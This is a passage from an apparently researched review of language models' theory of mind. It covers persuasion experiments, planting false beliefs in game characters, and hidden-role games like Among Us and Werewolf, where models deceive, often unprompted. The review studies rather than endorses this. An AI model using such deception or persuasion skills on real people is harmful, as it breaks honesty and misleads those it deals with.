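Of the four models, GPT-5 was the worst at answering questions about beliefs but by far the best at producing them. This is another crossover, since Gemini scored seven points higher than GPT-5 on the questions but did worse at the tasks. With 440 tasks, the seven-point difference is probably not chance, although the tasks are variations on a smaller number of goals. Even within one model, failing the questions was only weakly related to failing the task. GPT-5 brought about the right beliefs in 73 percent of the tasks whose questions it had got wrong and in 82 percent of those it had got right. The connection was somewhat stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 31 and 52 percent.

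Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs. They suggest that developers now train models heavily to act, so GPT-5 may do better when a task is presented as action than as a quiz. In that case, the crossover would reflect practice with a format as much as a separate ability.

GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the human participants, though its pass rates varied more across the five settings, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points against one for people. People and models were all less successful at creating false beliefs than true ones. Slater and colleagues regard this as a good sign for safety, since deception is the more worrying use, but they note that the gap in success was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other models.

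This bears on the argument over o3 because it shows that some language models can plan around other agents' beliefs. The tasks require a model to plan several steps ahead while keeping track of who has seen what. But nothing about the characters is hidden. The model controls all the events that determine their beliefs, and they always go where it sends them. In this respect the tasks resemble the revealed condition of MindGames with more steps added, and they don't show whether GPT-5 would ask a stranger the right questions. o3 dates from April 2025, so its 6 percent in the hidden condition shouldn't be taken as a limit on newer models.

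### How much depends on the listener

In Cheng and You's experiments, language models play both persuader and listener, and the persuader already has a description of the listener. It learns the true state of affairs and then writes whatever message it likes, unlike the prosecutor, who designs a test and is bound by its outcome.

The listener rates its support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation. The persuader's gain is the average rise in this rating over 475 claims taken from collections of human arguments. The table shows the gains of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training by one of two reinforcement learning methods.

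| Persuader | Listener | Gain after one message | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Small Llama, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Small Llama, untrained | Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Small Llama, trained | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Small Llama, trained | Mistral-7B | 1.45 | 1.67 |

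After three rounds with the Llama listener, the trained model's gain was 0.38, close to the 0.44 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but far from DeepSeek-R1's.

But the choice of listener matters even more than the choice of persuader. One message from the untrained small model moved Mistral about as far as three rounds with DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. A gain measured with one listener therefore depends as much on that listener's resistance as on the persuader's skill.

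The average rise of 1.8 points on a seven-point scale also suggests that the listeners weren't very rational. Every persuader argued for its claim, whether or not the facts favored it. By Bayes plausibility, a rational listener who knows this can't come to believe the claims more on average. Its average rating could still rise a little, because a small change in belief may move it from one rating to the next, but with a rise of 1.8 points it seems more likely that the listeners took the arguments at face value.

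Cheng and You present some evidence of adaptation. They found that larger models repeated themselves less from one round to the next, which they interpret as a sign of strategic disclosure, and that conversation helped most when the persuader was strong. But a persuader can vary its arguments without tailoring them to the target. When Cheng and You classified the tactics, they found that small and large models relied mostly on the same ones: evidence, credibility and the impact of the claim.

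To check a listener's reactions against human judgment, Cheng and You had 45 people rate 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama listener, and found that the listener's changes of mind were broadly reasonable in direction and size. The check did not include Mistral, the less resistant listener.

### Does information about the target help?

If persuasion depends on a model of the target, giving a persuader an accurate description of its target should help. MindGames tests this by comparing conditions in which the target's mind is hidden with conditions in which it is revealed, so that the description replaces what the persuader would otherwise have to infer. Whether the description helps depends on the target.

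With the program, the description raised o3's success from 6 to 65 percent. With people playing assigned tastes, success rose from 51 to 66 percent, which could be chance. There were so few games that the true effect might be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 36. With people's own preferences, success rose from 43 to 94 percent, but this increase was significant only when the researchers excluded some of the finished games. In the games they kept, the description multiplied o3's odds of winning by about 22. In all the finished games it multiplied them by 1.8, which could be chance.

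The filter may change the result because it keeps only the targets whose first choice fitted the tastes in the description, so the description was probably accurate for them. The other targets may have filled in the survey carelessly, or cared about something it didn't ask about, and a persuader who relied on their answers would have had an inaccurate description. If so, the filtered games show roughly how much a correct description helps a persuader, and the full set shows how much a short survey helps in practice. Some targets in the full set may also have favored the persuader's proposal from the start, which would further complicate the comparison.

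The description of the target did not reliably help human persuaders in any of the three experiments. Their success rate went from 29 to 22 percent against the program, from 34 to 35 percent when targets had assigned tastes, and from 37 to 54 percent when targets had real ones. The last change came closest to statistical significance (p = 0.077). Knowing the target helps a persuader only if it can use that knowledge to work out what to say, and the first experiment suggests that this calculation limited people.

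Larger trials have mostly tested whether language models can persuade people, rather than whether they model the person they are persuading. Moore and colleagues cite many such trials, including work by Hackenburg, Salvi and their respective colleagues, in which conversations with language models shifted people's views on policy, and some in which the models did better than human persuaders. They object that there are many ways to persuade someone in an open conversation. A model might have fitted its case to the person or recited an argument that works on most people, and researchers cannot tell which from the average change of opinion.

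To test whether knowing about the target makes a persuader more effective, a trial would need at least three versions of the same persuader: one with an accurate profile of the target, one with no profile, and one with someone else's profile. If the first beats the second, having a profile helps. But if the third does as well as the first, the gain came from sounding personal or from the longer prompt.

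## Records of play in hidden-role games: deceiving and detecting

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest. The best known is Werewolf, also called Mafia. The werewolves know one another and kill a villager each night. By day the survivors talk and then vote one player out. The villagers win if they vote out every werewolf, and the werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number. In the video game Among Us, impostors kill crewmates who are trying to finish a list of tasks, and players meet to discuss and vote when someone reports a body. Avalon adds a player who knows who the traitors are but has to hide it, because the traitors can still win by identifying that player. The Chameleon, the word game from the experiments on decoded beliefs, is also a hidden-role game.

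A werewolf has to make the others believe something false, so winning in that role depends largely on persuasion. A villager has to infer from talk and votes who is lying, which depends largely on opponent modeling. A language model that plays both roles therefore gets a separate score for each, under the same rules and format.

### Talk or moves

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) asked whether stronger models win as deceivers because they talk better or because they move better. In his game, players locked in a house search for a key while one of them, the killer, tries to murder the others. After each murder, the survivors each make a statement and then vote on whom to banish. Four OpenAI models played both roles. The table shows how often the innocent players banished the killer.

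| Innocents | Killer: GPT-3 Ada | Killer: GPT-3 Curie | Killer: GPT-3.5 | Killer: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara compared how often different models escaped banishment when they played the killer against the same innocents. The more advanced model escaped more often in 18 of 24 comparisons, but 16 of those 18 were between a GPT-3 model (Ada or Curie) and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Between Ada and Curie, or between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the more advanced model did better in only 2 of 8 comparisons, so the result mostly reflects a gap between two generations of models.

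The killers' moves differed little. More advanced models committed 1.40 murders a game and less advanced ones 1.38, and an eyewitness was present at 20 and 21 percent of the murders respectively. Players who hadn't seen the murder and had to rely on the discussion were less likely to vote against the more advanced killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Eyewitnesses were less likely to vote against the more advanced killer in only 55 percent of comparisons. O'Gara concludes that the stronger models won by persuading.

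This is an argument by elimination, and the moves weren't identical. Killers played by more advanced models usually waited longer before their first murder and let more innocents escape. A more direct test would have GPT-4 write the statements for a killer whose moves GPT-3 had chosen.

The same table contains a score for detecting. Averaged over the four killers, the GPT-3 models banished the killer in 32 percent of games and the two newer models in 55 percent. As killers, the GPT-3 models were banished in 57 percent of games and the newer ones in 30 percent. The newer models were better by roughly 25 percentage points in both roles, so these early results give no sign that deceiving and detecting are separable abilities.

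### Separate ratings for the two roles

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, report that language models deceive without being told to. Eighteen models, the most popular on one online service in April 2025, played 2,054 games of a text version of Among Us, each with two impostors and five crewmates. The prompts gave the rules but no examples of deception and no advice to deceive.

Each model has a deception rating for its games as an impostor and a detection rating for its games as a crewmate. Both are Elo ratings, which start at 1,500. An impostor rated R_i who faces crewmates with an average rating of R_c has an expected chance of winning of

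E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates averaging 1,500 is expected to win 64 percent of the time, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than other models. Smaller models and models without reasoning training detected deception about as well as the leading models did. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso infer that frontier models are improving more at deception than at detection.

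The difference in team size may explain part of this. If teams mix models at random, as the description suggests, an impostor is half of its team and a crewmate is a fifth. Suppose a team's strength is the average of its members', and one model is 100 points better than all the others in both roles. It would raise its team's strength by 50 points as an impostor and 20 as a crewmate, so its deception rating would settle 50 points above average and its detection rating 20. A single general ability could then produce the reported pattern, in which strong models are rated far above the others as impostors but close to them as crewmates.

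The detection rating also measures more than detection. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and impostors win if the game reaches its limit of 50 steps. A crewmate that plans an efficient route through the ship therefore gains rating points for calculation.

A crossover between two models would be stronger evidence that deceiving and detecting are separate abilities. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report one in 400 games with Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Phi-4, where Llama did better as an impostor and Phi-4 as a crewmate. But this could not have happened if each side consisted of a single model and the two had only faced each other. Every impostor win for one model would then be a crewmate loss for the other, so the model with the better impostor record would also have the better crewmate record. With single-model sides, the crossover would have to come from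 games in which a model faced copies of itself, and it may reflect how easily Llama fools Llama more than a separation between the two abilities.

GPT-4o-mini rated every step of the same 400 games from 1 to 10 for awareness, lying, deception and planning. These ratings are closer to scores for separate skills, but they rarely fell between 3 and 7, so the researchers used them only as yes-or-no labels. Crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth to gain trust. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a later study of Among Us by Milkowski and Weninger, who found that models deceive mostly by equivocating rather than lying outright.

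### Live arenas

Three public contests have since had newer models play Werewolf or Mafia.

| Contest | Who played | Main score | Scores by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINDGAMES arena, Secret Mafia | 55 agents in the final stage | One rating per agent | Only the spread across all agents |
| Kaggle Game Arena, Werewolf | Leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | One "Equilibrium Rating" per model | None in the launch announcement |
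| Foaster's Werewolf benchmark | Seven models at first, including GPT-5 | One Elo rating per model | A separate Elo for each role |

The MINDGAMES arena ran as a competition in 2025, and its organizers published their analysis as *MINDGAMES* (2026). Teams entered agents built on language models, from fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models to systems that added memory and planning steps to larger ones. Secret Mafia, one of the four games, has six players: two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers. Agents were rated with TrueSkill, which resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The organizers released the records of all games, so others can calculate each agent's scores by role.

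Those records also show that the ranking measured how well agents survived other agents' failures, and the organizers themselves read it that way. Half of the 882 final-stage games of Secret Mafia contained at least one invalid action. The top agent among the smaller models made such errors in only 4 of its 130 games but met opponents' errors in 129, and in 61 of those an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, against a normal length of 8 to 12, so hardly any players in them had time to deceive or detect. Defaults distorted the ratings in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game in much the same way.

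Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind and Kaggle set up for contests between models, added Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes it as a test of both detecting manipulation and deceiving, since models play both sides. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the first ranking. Each model has only one rating, so a reader can't tell whether the two led because they deceive well, detect deception well or both.

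Foaster's contest comes closest to measuring deception and detection separately. In Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, one model plays both wolves and another plays all four villagers, and each model gets separate Elo ratings as wolf and villager. GPT-5 was far ahead, winning 96.7 percent of its games according to The Decoder, so it must have been strong in both roles. Foaster reports that the models behind it had different strengths depending on the role. But each pair played only ten games per role, so modest differences between those models could be chance.

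### What a win rate by role contains

The rules alone can give one side a large advantage. Suppose that in six-player Mafia, with two mafia members, the mafia kill a villager on the first night and each vote removes a survivor at random. The first vote, among five players, removes a mafia member with probability 2/5. If it doesn't, two mafia members face two villagers and have won. If it does, another villager dies overnight, and the next vote removes the remaining mafia member with probability 1/3. The village therefore wins 2/5 × 1/3, or about 13 percent of games, and the mafia win the other 87 percent without persuading anyone. This calculation omits the doctor and detective, who would help the village somewhat.

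One MINDGAMES team reported that its agent won 16 percent of games as a villager and at least 88 percent as mafia, close to what random voting would give. The team's improvements, which included explicit records of what other players believe and want, raised the villager rate to 60 percent and left the mafia rate between 88 and 96 percent. This pattern looks like Sternberg's selective influence, with better opponent modeling and unchanged persuasion, but the mafia rate may have changed little because it was already so high.

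An invented example shows how to allow for the advantage. Suppose deceivers win 70 percent of all games in a contest.

| | Wins as deceiver | Wins as detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 70% | 30% |
| Model A | 72% | 40% |
| Model B | 60% | 45% |

Model A is 2 points better than the average model at deceiving and 10 points better at detecting, even though it seems to be a much better deceiver than detector. Comparing A with B in the same role doesn't require adjusting for the average, because the role gives both models the same advantage. A scores 12 points higher than B as a deceiver and 5 points lower as a detector. The ranking reverses between roles, but with 100 games per role, the 5-point gap could easily be chance.

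The "role advantage" reported in *MINDGAMES* doesn't correct for some roles being easier to win with. It subtracts a model's average win rate across roles from its win rate in one role, so almost every model appears to be good at playing mafia. Separate Elo ratings for deception and detection have the same problem. If deceivers win 70 percent of games between equally good models, deception ratings end up about 147 points above detection ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso correct for this by comparing each model with the average rating in each role, but they don't correct for the effect of team size.

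Teammates are less of a problem in Foaster's design, where each side is a single model, but the strength of the opposition matters in every design. In O'Gara's table, innocents played by Curie banished a GPT-3.5 killer in 12 percent of games, while innocents played by GPT-4 banished the same killer in 46 percent. His comparisons rightly hold the innocents fixed. The MINDGAMES organizers now offer something similar, a frozen set of opponents that made few errors. A new agent plays 96 games of Secret Mafia against them and gets a win rate for each role. It plays as mafia in only about 32 of those games, so its mafia win rate could be off by 17 points either way.

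Scores against a fixed set of opponents are comparable, but they don't isolate skill at deceiving or detecting. The essay *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* argues that talk should be worth very little between perfect players. If talk helped the villagers, the mafia could behave exactly like villagers, and if it helped the mafia, the villagers could ignore it and vote at random. The detective and doctor complicate this, but a high score for deceiving still largely reflects villagers who listened when they shouldn't have. A low score may reflect reluctance to lie, since several MINDGAMES teams found that their models avoided outright lies even as mafia. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso stress that their ratings measure the capability to deceive, not the willingness.

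The two roles also require some of the same abilities. A wolf has to keep track of what the villagers know and suspect. In one of Foaster's games, the model Kimi K2, playing a wolf, wondered aloud why the wolves had targeted Alice. Nobody had died that night, and only the wolves and the witch, a villager who can save a victim, knew who the target was. When Alice noticed, Kimi K2 claimed to be the witch. The claim fitted everything the others knew and kept it in the game a while longer, until the real witch killed it. The slip was a failure of opponent modeling in the role that is supposed to measure persuasion, and the recovery needed both abilities.

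Detecting has the reverse problem, because a villager can sometimes do well without much opponent modeling. Mittal (2026) notes in *Triadic Werewolf* that every clue in the ordinary game points to a single hidden side, so a model with a good feel for language can score well without thinking about anyone's incentives. Her version adds a third party, the Jester, to make that harder.

Votes isolate persuasion better than wins do. O'Gara's count of how non-witnesses voted depends much more on what the killer said than on how the killer moved. In some games, Foaster also records each player's voting intention before and after every message, which shows how much that message changed it. A researcher could run a substitution test by showing the wolf the villagers' current intentions before it speaks. If its messages then changed more votes, its weakness was in judging those intentions; if not, it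 was in its arguments or its choice of whom to accuse.

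## Theory-of-mind test scores as predictors of play

Scores on written theory-of-mind tests turned out to be weak predictors of how well people handle opponents. If they predicted this well for models, researchers could skip many games. Win rates in games like Werewolf take a lot of work to collect, and they are hard to interpret because role, team size and the strength of the opposition all affect them. A written test takes little work to run, and each answer is either right or wrong.

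### What the tests contain

Most written tests build on the story of Sally's marble. A model reads a story or a conversation and answers a question about someone in it. *Jev-ToM* (2026) reviews several of the best-known tests, which differ in what the characters can know and in how much reasoning the questions require.

| Test | Material | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Stories about objects that change places | Where a character thinks an object is |
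| Hi-ToM | Similar stories with more layers | What one character thinks another thinks, and so on |
| BigToM | AI-generated stories built on causal templates | What a character believes or will do |
| OpenToM | Characters with personalities and preferences | Their intentions and states of mind |
| ToMATO | Scenes role-played by language models with private thoughts | Beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge |
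| MMToM-QA | A person searching for something at home | The person's goal and beliefs together |

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests models on conversations in which some participants miss part of what the others say. Suppose Priya leaves to take a call, and her colleagues move a meeting from two o'clock to three while she is away. A tester can ask whether Priya knows the new time, who does know it, or when Priya will turn up. All three answers follow from the same fact, so a model that gets only one of them right probably never worked out who knew what. To catch this, *FANToM* includes several types of question for each inference. The leading models of 2023 did significantly worse than people, even with step-by-step reasoning or extra training.

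*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests separately whether a model can identify a person's mental state and whether it can use that to predict or judge the person's behavior. Suppose a sealed carton contains sour milk and Omar carries it to the till. The model might have to say whether Omar knows the milk is sour, predict whether he will pay or complain, or judge whether paying is sensible. Gu and colleagues report a gap in performance between the first question and the other two. All three test literal theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it, because the model does not choose an action of its own.

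### How researchers read high scores

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) summarizes the early results. Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of a set of false-belief tasks, and argued that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on a wider set of tests, and Street and colleagues reported adult-level performance on questions about nested beliefs.

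Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to false-belief stories significantly lowered models' performance, though the changes should not make the stories harder for someone following the plot. Some small changes alter the right answer. For example, if Anne moves the marble to a glass box, Sally will see it when she returns and go straight to it. A model that has only learned how such stories usually end will still answer that she looks in the basket. If 95 stories in 100 end the usual way, that model scores 95 percent, so a high average can hide the failure.

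The tests may also be in the training data, along with many novels in which people act on mistaken beliefs. A model could then have memorized the answers or learned cues that work for most stories. The tests themselves can also contain cues. ToMi controls for regularities in the answers that had let models pass earlier tests without tracking who had seen what. A contaminated score might still predict play, since models that remember more may also play better. But there would be no particular reason to expect it to, and the prediction could fail for the next model.

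A single total score can also mix several abilities. *OmniToM* (2026) lists recursive beliefs, access to information, implied meaning, intentions and emotions among the parts of theory of mind. A poker player needs some of these far more than others. *OmniToM* also argues that a correct final answer may come from a shortcut. At a 2026 workshop described in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests and said that the core of theory of mind is a trait that generalizes across contexts within one individual.

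### The same decision about fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested how far GPT-4o's answers generalize. In their first setting, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket in the opposite corner of the room. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what each held, what Jason believed each held and which fruits he liked, and asked which container he would open.

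Jason should open the box unless he thinks it contains only fruit he dislikes and the basket contains something he likes. The basket is the right answer in only 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so always answering "box" would give the right answer 85 percent of the time. GPT-4o did better. Of the simple models the researchers compared it with, its predictions agreed best with the one that takes account of beliefs, desires and effort, as people do.

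The second setting was a film festival with one two-hour film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90, so the visitor couldn't see both. Each was an action film, a romance or a mixture. Every situation with fruit had an exact counterpart with films, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 when GPT-4o inferred the character's beliefs from an action, but only 0.18 when it inferred desires.

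The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent within each setting. If it concludes that Jason walked to the basket because he dislikes apples, it should also predict that a Jason who dislikes apples will walk to the basket. In both settings, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement that a single causal model would give. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and explanations are unrelated, but imperfect agreement is not enough to show that.

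Part of the result has less damning explanations. Waiting 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so a sensible observer might expect fewer people to do it. The researchers think the change from effort to time probably explains why GPT-4o agreed less with the human-like model at the festival. They also tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and did not let it reason in writing before answering. They expect other models to do similarly but have not tested this. Still, GPT-4o's score on one set of stories was a poor predictor of its score on an equivalent set, and playing a game differs from either set much more than the sets differ from each other.

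### Where newer models stand

By 2026 the classic false-belief question hardly distinguished leading models. Ackerman put it to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, without letting them reason in writing first, and they made one mistake in about 300 answers. Harder questions leave more room for scores to differ, and even the strongest models missed some about Slater and colleagues' longer stories.

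Performance also still varies between models on broader tests, such as *CogToM* (2026) by Tong, Yue and colleagues. It has more than 8,000 questions from 46 kinds of psychological test, covering much more than false beliefs, and 49 people checked them. The 22 models tested included GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max.

Some published comparisons describe older models than their dates suggest, or limit the models in ways that may affect their scores. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reuses scores from an earlier paper because testing the newest reasoning models would have cost too much. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with models that answer directly, and caps output at 2,048 tokens where the model allows it. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, a 1,024-token cap led to many default moves, so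 a reasoning model's low score under a cap like this may mean only that it ran out of tokens.

### Knowing what a teammate thinks and telling him

Ackerman's own test scores a model's actions. The model plays on a team with B against C and D. It reads who is in a room, who leaves and which objects move between containers. Then it learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model may ask someone what a container holds, tell someone what a container holds, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, and passing has no penalty.

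In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will be asked what is in the bag, and he still thinks it is the apple. The model should tell him about the ball, because it loses half a point by speaking but gains one if he answers correctly. If B had watched the swap, the model would lose half a point for nothing by telling him. If an opponent were going to be asked instead, the model should keep quiet or lie.

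Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, with ten people as a baseline. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. Some newer ones matched the people at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognizing that it might itself be out of date. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

He then ran two controls to find out why models without reasoning failed. In one, he asked them directly who knew or believed what. In the other, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and kept the rules and payoffs the same. The table shows averages for models that had at least partly succeeded in the main experiment. In the two columns for actions, a model that always chose the same action would score 50 percent.

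| What the model has to recognize | Answers a question about it | Acts on the story | Acts on a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| That its own information may be out of date | 61.5% | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Whether its teammate knows the answer | 95.0% | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| A teammate's false belief | 99.7% | 64.3% | 97.4% |

The last row is the clearest case in this literature of a written test mispredicting play. The models almost always knew what B falsely believed, yet they chose the right action only 64 percent of the time, with an interval from 50 to 79. When the list supplied the beliefs, as a form of substitution test, the models acted on them nearly perfectly, so they understood the payoffs. By contrast, in Riemer and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3, much of the regret remained even when the model was given the opponent's next move.

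The two tasks in that row differ in difficulty, though. A model needs only B's belief to answer the question, but to choose the action it must also know what is in the bag, notice whether B's belief matches, and decide whether telling him is worth half a point. Models without reasoning tended to tell B automatically. If they always told him when he was wrong, a score of 64 percent means that they correctly kept quiet in only 29 percent of the cases in which he was right. Much of the failure may therefore come from a tendency to inform people, which the written question doesn't test.

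Ackerman found evidence that models were tracking beliefs by making the stories longer. For models without reasoning, extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect on scores, but extra changes in who knew what lowered them. Across these models, the scores for judging other players correlated with one another, but none correlated with the score for recognizing the model's own ignorance. One theory-of-mind score may therefore fail to predict another, even when the two are closely related.

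A model's scores also depend on how readily it lies. Models that reasoned told opponents more lies than models that didn't, and chose better when to lie. But the newest versions Ackerman tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, perhaps because of how their developers had trained their character. A forecast of how well such a model bluffs would have to account for this. Ackerman's scenarios are also single decisions with a known right answer, so they are closer to a test than to a match.

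### Classic tests inside a word game

In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) gave models two classic theory-of-mind tests and had some of them play Decrypto, the game in which the tests were set. Alice and Bob share four secret words, numbered 1 to 4, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. In each round Alice gets a three-digit code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, perhaps "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob, who has the words, and Eve, who doesn't, both guess the code. Eve sees all the earlier hints and codes, so if "lightning" and "Zeus" both stood for 3, she can guess that word 3 has to do with storms. Alice and Bob lose after two wrong guesses by Bob or two correct ones by Eve, and win if they survive eight rounds.

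Alice's hints must be clear to Bob but obscure to Eve, so she has to track what each of them knows. Lupu and colleagues chose the game because it requires no mathematics and no memory of where objects have moved, either of which can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

They recorded ten games with people as Alice and Bob, then replayed the human hints with a model in place of Bob or Eve.

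| Player | Wrong guesses as Bob, ten games | Correct guesses as Eve, ten games |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| People | 11 | not tested |

Claude 3.7 was the best model overall and came close to the human Bobs. A Bob with 20 wrong guesses lost every game because of them.

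The first test adapts an experiment in which children see a Smarties box, find pencils inside and must say what they had thought it contained. At each turn after the first, Eve guesses the four secret words. In separate prompts, the researchers show her the real words and ask what she had thought they were, or what a second eavesdropper would think. She passes the weak version if she gives any answer other than the real words, and the strong version if she reproduces her earlier guess. Most models did well on the weak version, with Llama 3.1 70B slightly ahead of newer models, including Claude 3.7 and o1. No model exceeded 10 percent on the strong version, which is harsh because each prompt was independent and the model had no record of the guess it was supposed to reproduce.

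In the second test, Alice gives her hints and then predicts Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code correctly about 52 percent of the time, but nearly every model predicted that she would get it right on almost every turn. This included the first turn, when she has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Only Llama pointed this out. Telling the models explicitly that Eve did not know the words made no difference. The other models evidently answered from what they themselves knew.

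Lupu and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models are significantly worse than older ones at some theory-of-mind tasks, and the 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* repeats the finding. But the ranking depends on the measure. Llama did worse than the others when the score was the share of Eve's guesses that Alice predicted correctly. A model that always predicts that Eve will guess correctly is right about 52 percent of the time without taking her perspective, so plain accuracy rewards the error the test is meant to detect.

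At face value, the results in Decrypto suggest that theory-of-mind scores don't predict play, because Claude 3.7 played much better than Llama 3.1 70B but did no better on the tests. However, the prediction test examines models as Alice, who writes the hints, while the table measures their play as Bob and Eve, with people writing the hints. Bob and Eve can do well by knowing which words go together, and a larger or newer model may simply know more of these associations. The test is most likely to predict how well a model writes hints. Even there, the models' own answers suggest a problem, because an Alice who really expected Eve to crack every code should have chosen different hints.

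Two simple programs in the same study show how much playing well can depend on the partner. They choose and interpret hints by calculating how similar words are, without modeling other players. Two copies of one program can coordinate almost flawlessly on hints that outsiders can't follow, but the programs lost every game in which they had to interpret hints from people. DORA had the same trouble with unfamiliar players in Diplomacy.

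### What would count as prediction

A test predicts play if scores taken before the games show which of several models will do better, including models that were not used to build the forecast. Decrypto compares too few models to establish this, and Ackerman's correlations are only between parts of his own test.

*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) reports both a theory-of-mind score and a game score for each model. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. When a model gives a hint, it writes down its reason and how it expects the other player to interpret the hint, and the other player writes down its actual interpretation. Another language model then scores how well these statements match. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62 out of 100 for interpreting hints and 21 for predicting how the other player would interpret its hints, but its average game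 score was only 3.5, with a standard deviation of 4.4 over ten rounds.

A correlation between such columns wouldn't show that a written test predicts play, because both scores come from the same games. A clear hint improves both scores, since it is easy to interpret and tells the other player which card to play. To be a useful forecast of play, the theory-of-mind score has to come from outside those games.

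Even with separate scores, a correlation across a few models is weak evidence. If a researcher gives 12 models a written test, has them play a tournament and finds a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.83, so the true relationship could be absent or very strong. With 28 models, the number Ackerman tested, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.74. Noisy game scores also lower the observed correlation. If real differences between models account for only half of the variation in win rates and 90 percent of the variation in test scores, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.4.

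General ability is a bigger problem. A large, recent model tends to do better at nearly everything, and Ackerman found that scores on his tasks rose with overall ability when models could reason. Suppose the test and the tournament correlate at 0.6, the test correlates with general ability at 0.8 and the tournament correlates with it at 0.7. The partial correlation, which measures how closely the test and the tournament are related among models of equal general ability, is

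(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.09

The test would then add almost nothing to what a general benchmark already showed. Distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.09 from zero would take more than 400 models, so adding a few to a leaderboard would not settle the question. The partial correlation can also understate the role of theory of mind. If general ability consists partly of theory of mind, holding it constant removes some of what the researcher wanted to measure.

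A better approach is to compare how well a test predicts earnings in different games. Riemer and colleagues propose a measure of how much a game rewards adapting to the opponent. It is the average regret from taking the best strategy against one randomly chosen opponent and playing it against another. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents who always make the same throw, that strategy wins, ties and loses a third of the time each, so the average regret is 1 per round. In a prisoner's dilemma against opponents who always cooperate or always defect, defecting is best against both, so the average regret is 0. A test of opponent modeling should help predict earnings in games like rock-paper-scissors but not in games like this prisoner's dilemma. If it predicted both equally well, it would probably be measuring general ability.

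Scores must also vary between models to predict how they play. Ackerman's six models all scored between 98 and 100 percent on the false-belief question, so those scores could not have predicted which of them would act well.

### Raising theory of mind and watching the play

Researchers can also improve a model's skill at what a test measures and check whether it then plays better, as it should if play depends on that skill. The model's general ability hardly changes, so it would not explain any improvement.

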